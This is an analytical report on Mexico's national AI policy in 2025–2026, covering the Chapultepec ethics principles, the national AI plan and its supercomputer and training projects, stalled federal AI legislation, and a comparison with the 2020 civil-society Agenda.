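The Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones (ATDT), the federal digital agency, is a ministry in all but name, as Salazar noted in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026), a column in the newspaper El Financiero. AI is only part of its work. Its main objective, according to an OECD database entry, *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, is to digitise procedures that people currently have to carry out in person. The other agency is Secihti, the science ministry, which promotes research and public computing.

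On 11 June 2025 the heads of the two agencies, José Antonio Peña Merino of ATDT and Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez of Secihti, opened a joint forum to develop proposals on AI and supercomputing. Eruviel Ávila Villaseñor, who chaired the science committee of the Chamber of Deputies, also took part in the opening. According to the programme from Secihti (2025), participants would include researchers, technologists, and representatives of international organisations and the private sector. It did not mention civil society, which IA2030Mx and ANIA had both included. The first presentation was about a national network for AI and high-performance computing, so officials came with at least one project of their own.

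It is less clear what either agency can require of anyone who builds or uses AI. Legal 500 (2026), in its guide for lawyers, expected ATDT to issue regulations and standards but reported no change as of July 2026, 21 months into Sheinbaum's term. According to the same guide, the national development plan for 2025–2030 includes a commitment to use tools such as AI to improve public services and policy design. The 2024 proposal had asked the next government to put AI in that plan, but a commitment that ministries will use AI is much narrower than a national AI policy.

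### The Chapultepec Principles

The government set out its ethical position on AI before it published a plan. Secihti and ATDT presented the *Principios de Chapultepec*, a declaration of ethics and good practices for using and developing AI, at a forum in Mexico City's National Museum of Anthropology. The declaration is dated 29 January 2026.

The declaration starts from the view that technological advances are never socially neutral and sets out ten principles. *Mexico Unveils National Declaration on Ethical AI to Guide Public Policy*, a post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, summarises most of them. Under these principles, AI should expand people's rights rather than restrict them. Someone must be clearly responsible for any decision that AI supports, and nobody should automate a process with a system they cannot explain. The declaration also describes data as a public good that its holders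 must handle responsibly. The remaining principles cover collective governance, cultural and linguistic diversity, national needs, education and public value.

At the launch, Secihti and ATDT (2026) called the declaration a guiding framework for designing, implementing and evaluating AI systems "in the country", which would include private ones. But its most concrete principles make most sense for government. For example, a ministry that used software to decide who received a benefit would have to make an official answerable for each decision, and could not use the software if nobody could explain the results.

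Like the voluntary principles of November 2018, the new Principles are a guiding framework and do not oblige a ministry to do any of this. Nor can a declaration create penalties. Under the 2018 principles, agencies were asked to explain how a system reached its decisions. The new ones go further on this point and would rule out systems whose decisions cannot be explained. This could exclude many uses of large language models, because developers often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer.

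The agencies also described the January forum as a way to open a national dialogue on AI. They presented the finished declaration at the same event, so that dialogue could influence later policy but not the Principles. Any outside influence on the text must have come earlier, perhaps through the June 2025 forum.

### What the national plan contains

Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that the government presented the PNIA in April 2026 but that it became widely known only in early September. Salazar agrees that the document had been available for months, and says it gained prominence in September because the president decided it should. He also reports that ATDT wrote it.

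The plan's central aim is to avoid technological dependence on foreign corporations. According to Aristegui Noticias, the plan defines technological sovereignty as a collective capacity to direct scientific innovation towards the population's interests. It applies this idea mainly to computing, data storage, training and public services.

The largest investment is in Coatlicue, a national supercomputer. Federal bodies have allocated about 6 billion pesos to it, and the first stone was due to be laid in June 2026. Aristegui Noticias gives no date for completion. Officials also spent US$7 million modernising a data centre in Aguascalientes that stores government information, and they are preparing a second site in Tulancingo.

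For training, the plan relies on the Centro Público de Formación en Inteligencia Artificial, a free public programme with a first intake of 10,000 students. Infotec, a public technology institute, and the Tecnológico Nacional de México, a network of public colleges, developed the programme with international companies. El Cronista lists Google, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Meta, IBM and Salesforce among them, and Aristegui Noticias puts the total at 14. The Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial ("AI factory"), a separate team of 100 experts, designs software in the public interest and completed or consolidated six priority projects in its first year. The government has also launched Ventanilla 24/7, a tool that uses language models to help people find a federal procedure by describing it in everyday words.

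Much of this predates the plan. Applications to the training centre opened in November 2025, and the Chapultepec Principles, which the plan incorporates, were already three months old. The plan is therefore partly an inventory of current projects, which makes it more credible than a list of wishes. Salazar praises it for considering capacities and infrastructure that Mexico really has. Including current projects also makes it harder to tell what the government will do because of the plan and what it would have done anyway.

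In *La Estrategia Nacional de IA*, an October 2026 column for Hora Cero, José Reyez wrote about the publication of what he called Mexico's first national AI strategy. He probably meant the PNIA, since his column appeared about five weeks after the plan came to public attention and Aristegui Noticias also calls the PNIA a national strategy. He could also have meant a national plan that the Senate's AI commission promised in April to accompany its proposed law, but the commission had not yet brought that law to a vote. Calling either document the first overlooks the 2018 strategy.

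### The case for the plan and its critics

The government's main argument is that countries without their own technological capacity will have to accept decisions made elsewhere. In a July press release, Secihti (2026) argued that Latin American and Caribbean countries must cooperate to turn knowledge into innovation or remain dependent. It cited Coatlicue and a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI as part of Mexico's response, along with training, access to knowledge and clear rules.

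This partly answers a criticism that Robles Belmont and Sued made of the 2024 proposal, which left large-scale computing mostly to private investment. With a public supercomputer, Mexican researchers could work on problems that foreign companies have little reason to study, and a public body could decide who gets to use it. The machine would still need imported chips, and the training centre's partners are among the foreign corporations the government wants to depend on less. Their courses may be good, but students who learn on one company's products often keep using them at work.

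Critics have focused on how the government will carry out the plan. Salazar points out that the plan is not a law or a presidential decree and has no mechanisms for implementation. He thinks it could become the basis for future regulation, but only if the government makes it binding. Reyez complains in the title of his column that the plan "arrives late and promises more than it schedules".

Rodolfo Hernández Espinosa of the finance ministry also seemed to want more than the PNIA. His slides for gLOCAL Evaluation Week, a series of events on evaluating public programmes, date from June 2026, two months after the government presented the plan. In them he described the plan as setting out a strategic vision, but he also listed a coordinated national strategy, with different uses of AI for federal, state and municipal government, among the things Mexico still required. He added that AI had a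 limited place in public administration.

Specialists were still making similar complaints on 22 September, when they told the news agency EFE that Mexico had no national vision of its role in AI and needed to develop more capacities and applications of its own, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026). The PNIA addresses both subjects, so they either did not know of it or did not think it was enough. In March, *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (Martínez-Del Campo and Niño-Mendoza, 2026) had found that Mexico lacked a comprehensive strategy and that its digital policy had poor continuity. The PNIA at least partly addresses the first problem. Whether it addresses the second will be clear only after a change of government, because the plan has no legal force and a later president could drop it as easily as López Obrador dropped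 the 2018 strategy.

Mexico scored 47.03 out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Latin American AI index and ranked eighth of 18 countries, Hora Cero reports. Its score was 4.4 points above the regional average of 42.63 but 23.5 points below Chile's. Mexico had ranked sixth in 2024, but the fall is weak evidence of decline because the index's designers change its indicators between editions. The 2025 edition predates both the Principles and the plan, so it gives a rough starting point for the plan but cannot be used to judge whether either has worked.

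### A general law that has not arrived

Only Congress can make most of these commitments binding on companies, and it has been discussing how to do so. The Senate's AI commission held six round tables in 2024 and 2025, and a draft federal law on "ethical, sovereign, and inclusive" AI came out for discussion in April 2025, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*.

The commission's starting point is a working document from July 2025. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) describes its proposal for a general law, the kind of Mexican law that divides responsibilities between the federal government and the states. Congress would first have to amend Articles 3 and 73 of the Constitution. The change to Article 73 would give Congress an express power to legislate on AI. Congress would then have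 to align 17 other laws and regulations.

The proposed law would sort AI systems by risk. It would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour. High-risk systems would face stricter controls, and limited-risk ones would face transparency duties. All other systems would stay under the ordinary rules for each activity.

On 11 February, Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, from the governing party Morena, presented a bill to create a national AI agency (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026). The agency would classify AI systems, set criteria for assessing their impact and coordinate a national system. The bill would cover government and companies, with fines that depend on the effects of an offence and on how much the offender gained. It does not start from a constitutional reform, which could make it quicker to pass, but it would concentrate responsibilities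 in a federal agency, whereas the commission would share them with the states. The Senate sent the bill to committee and has not approved it.

The commission said on 21 April 2026 that it was ready to present its own bill. On 30 April it announced that it was preparing a legal framework and an accompanying national plan, but the legislative session ended that week without a bill reaching the floor.

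Rules for particular activities have moved faster. Since 14 May 2026, cloning an artist's recognisable voice with AI has required a written agreement covering permitted uses and pay, according to El Economista's *Hay 200 iniciativas estatales vinculadas con la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). A labour reform published in December 2024 requires digital work platforms, such as delivery apps, to tell workers about the automated systems that affect their working conditions. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) reports that Congress has amended industrial property law to cover trade mark infringements committed with AI, and that Supreme Court rulings recognise human authorship in AI-assisted work. Data protection law also applies whenever a system processes information that can identify someone.

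These rules protect artists, platform workers and trade mark owners from specific harms, but they do not cover most of the risks in the commission's draft. For instance, a company would have no general duty under them to assess an AI system's risks before using it to reject loan applications.

State legislatures have also received about 200 initiatives on some aspect of AI and approved 39 of them, according to a count by Manuel Haces-Aviña, a public policy manager at Meta in Mexico. Chiapas was the only state without an initiative, and only two states had adopted a definition of AI. Many of the proposals deal with digital violence and fake intimate images. Haces-Aviña used the count to argue for a single federal law, which Meta and the rest of the industry would prefer to different rules in each state. His figure may be right, but a broad definition of an AI initiative would help his argument,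 and the 39 approved measures are a better guide to what the law requires.

Sheinbaum has moved gradually towards regulation. On 17 June she acknowledged that Mexico had no specific AI law, and on 6 July she announced a national discussion, with regional forums planned for August and September. She was also preparing a proposal on minors. *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (Uribe, 2026) reports that on 24 September she opposed banning AI and asked experts and citizens to join a debate on its effects.

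In late September EFE still expected a general law by the end of 2026. The Academia Mexicana de la Comunicación, an association in the communication field, made 58 proposals after analysing an AI bill in the Senate, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026).

On 3 December, Sheinbaum called regulation "indispensable" but said that discussion forums would begin in 2027, as Gutierrez reported in *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). Specialists, legislators and representatives of various sectors will take part, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (2026). A law before the end of 2026 is therefore very unlikely. Sheinbaum's support could help a bill through Congress, where her party and its allies have a majority,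 but she has not said which of the competing designs she favours. Mexicans will also elect a new Chamber of Deputies in 2027, which may leave less time for a complicated reform.

### How the plan compares with the 2020 Agenda

The coalition's six themes are a convenient way to compare its Agenda with the federal plan.

| Theme | 2020 Agenda | PNIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Continual review of the human rights approach | The Chapultepec Principles |
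| Government | Best practices and a strong governance framework | Ventanilla 24/7 and public-interest software |
| Research | A scientific advisory committee and a national AI centre with state branches | The Coatlicue supercomputer |
| Skills | Work on AI knowledge, starting with computing students and later reaching the public | A free training centre with 10,000 students in its first intake |
| Data and cybersecurity | Reviews of data protection law and the National Cybersecurity Strategy | Data centres in Aguascalientes and Tulancingo |
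| Mexicans abroad | A chatbot for paperwork and a course for diplomats | No separate programme in Aristegui Noticias' account |

The first five subjects recur, but the means have changed. On data, for example, the coalition wanted Congress to change the law so that developers could use more Mexican data, while the federal plan concerns where the state stores its own data. The coalition's research proposals mostly concerned people and institutions, while the government is buying equipment. It will need researchers with the time and skills to use that equipment.

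Federal policy does not seem to address Mexicans abroad separately. The coalition wanted a chatbot for them, while the similar Ventanilla 24/7 helps the general public find government procedures. Aristegui Noticias' account also does not mention the international scientific committee or the national centre with state branches that the coalition proposed, although the planned computing network might do some of the same work.

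The emphasis on sovereignty and public computing is clearly new. The coalition had no money to build infrastructure, but the federal government can pay for a supercomputer, and the plan includes a cost for it.

There is little sign that the plan drew on the Agenda. Aristegui Noticias's description of the plan does not mention IA2030Mx, its proposals or any public consultation. The nearest known equivalent to a consultation is the June 2025 forum, where officials sought proposals from invited experts, but nobody has shown which of those proposals reached the final text. IA2030Mx, by contrast, had based its Agenda on a national survey and six working groups.

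Officials knew about the Agenda, because Secihti described it in its 2025 slides. The slides also list nine groups that promote AI in Mexico, including computing societies, industry associations and a United Nations agency, but IA2030Mx is not among them. C Minds appears only as a partner in fAIrLAC, an initiative that also involves the Inter-American Development Bank, Tecnológico de Monterrey and the state of Jalisco.

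The subjects shared by the Agenda and the federal plan are weak evidence of influence, since almost any national AI plan covers ethics, research, skills, data and government. The 2018 readiness report had already covered all five. A shared idea that few other plans contain would be stronger evidence, but the Agenda's most distinctive theme, Mexicans abroad, is the one with no obvious counterpart in the federal plan.
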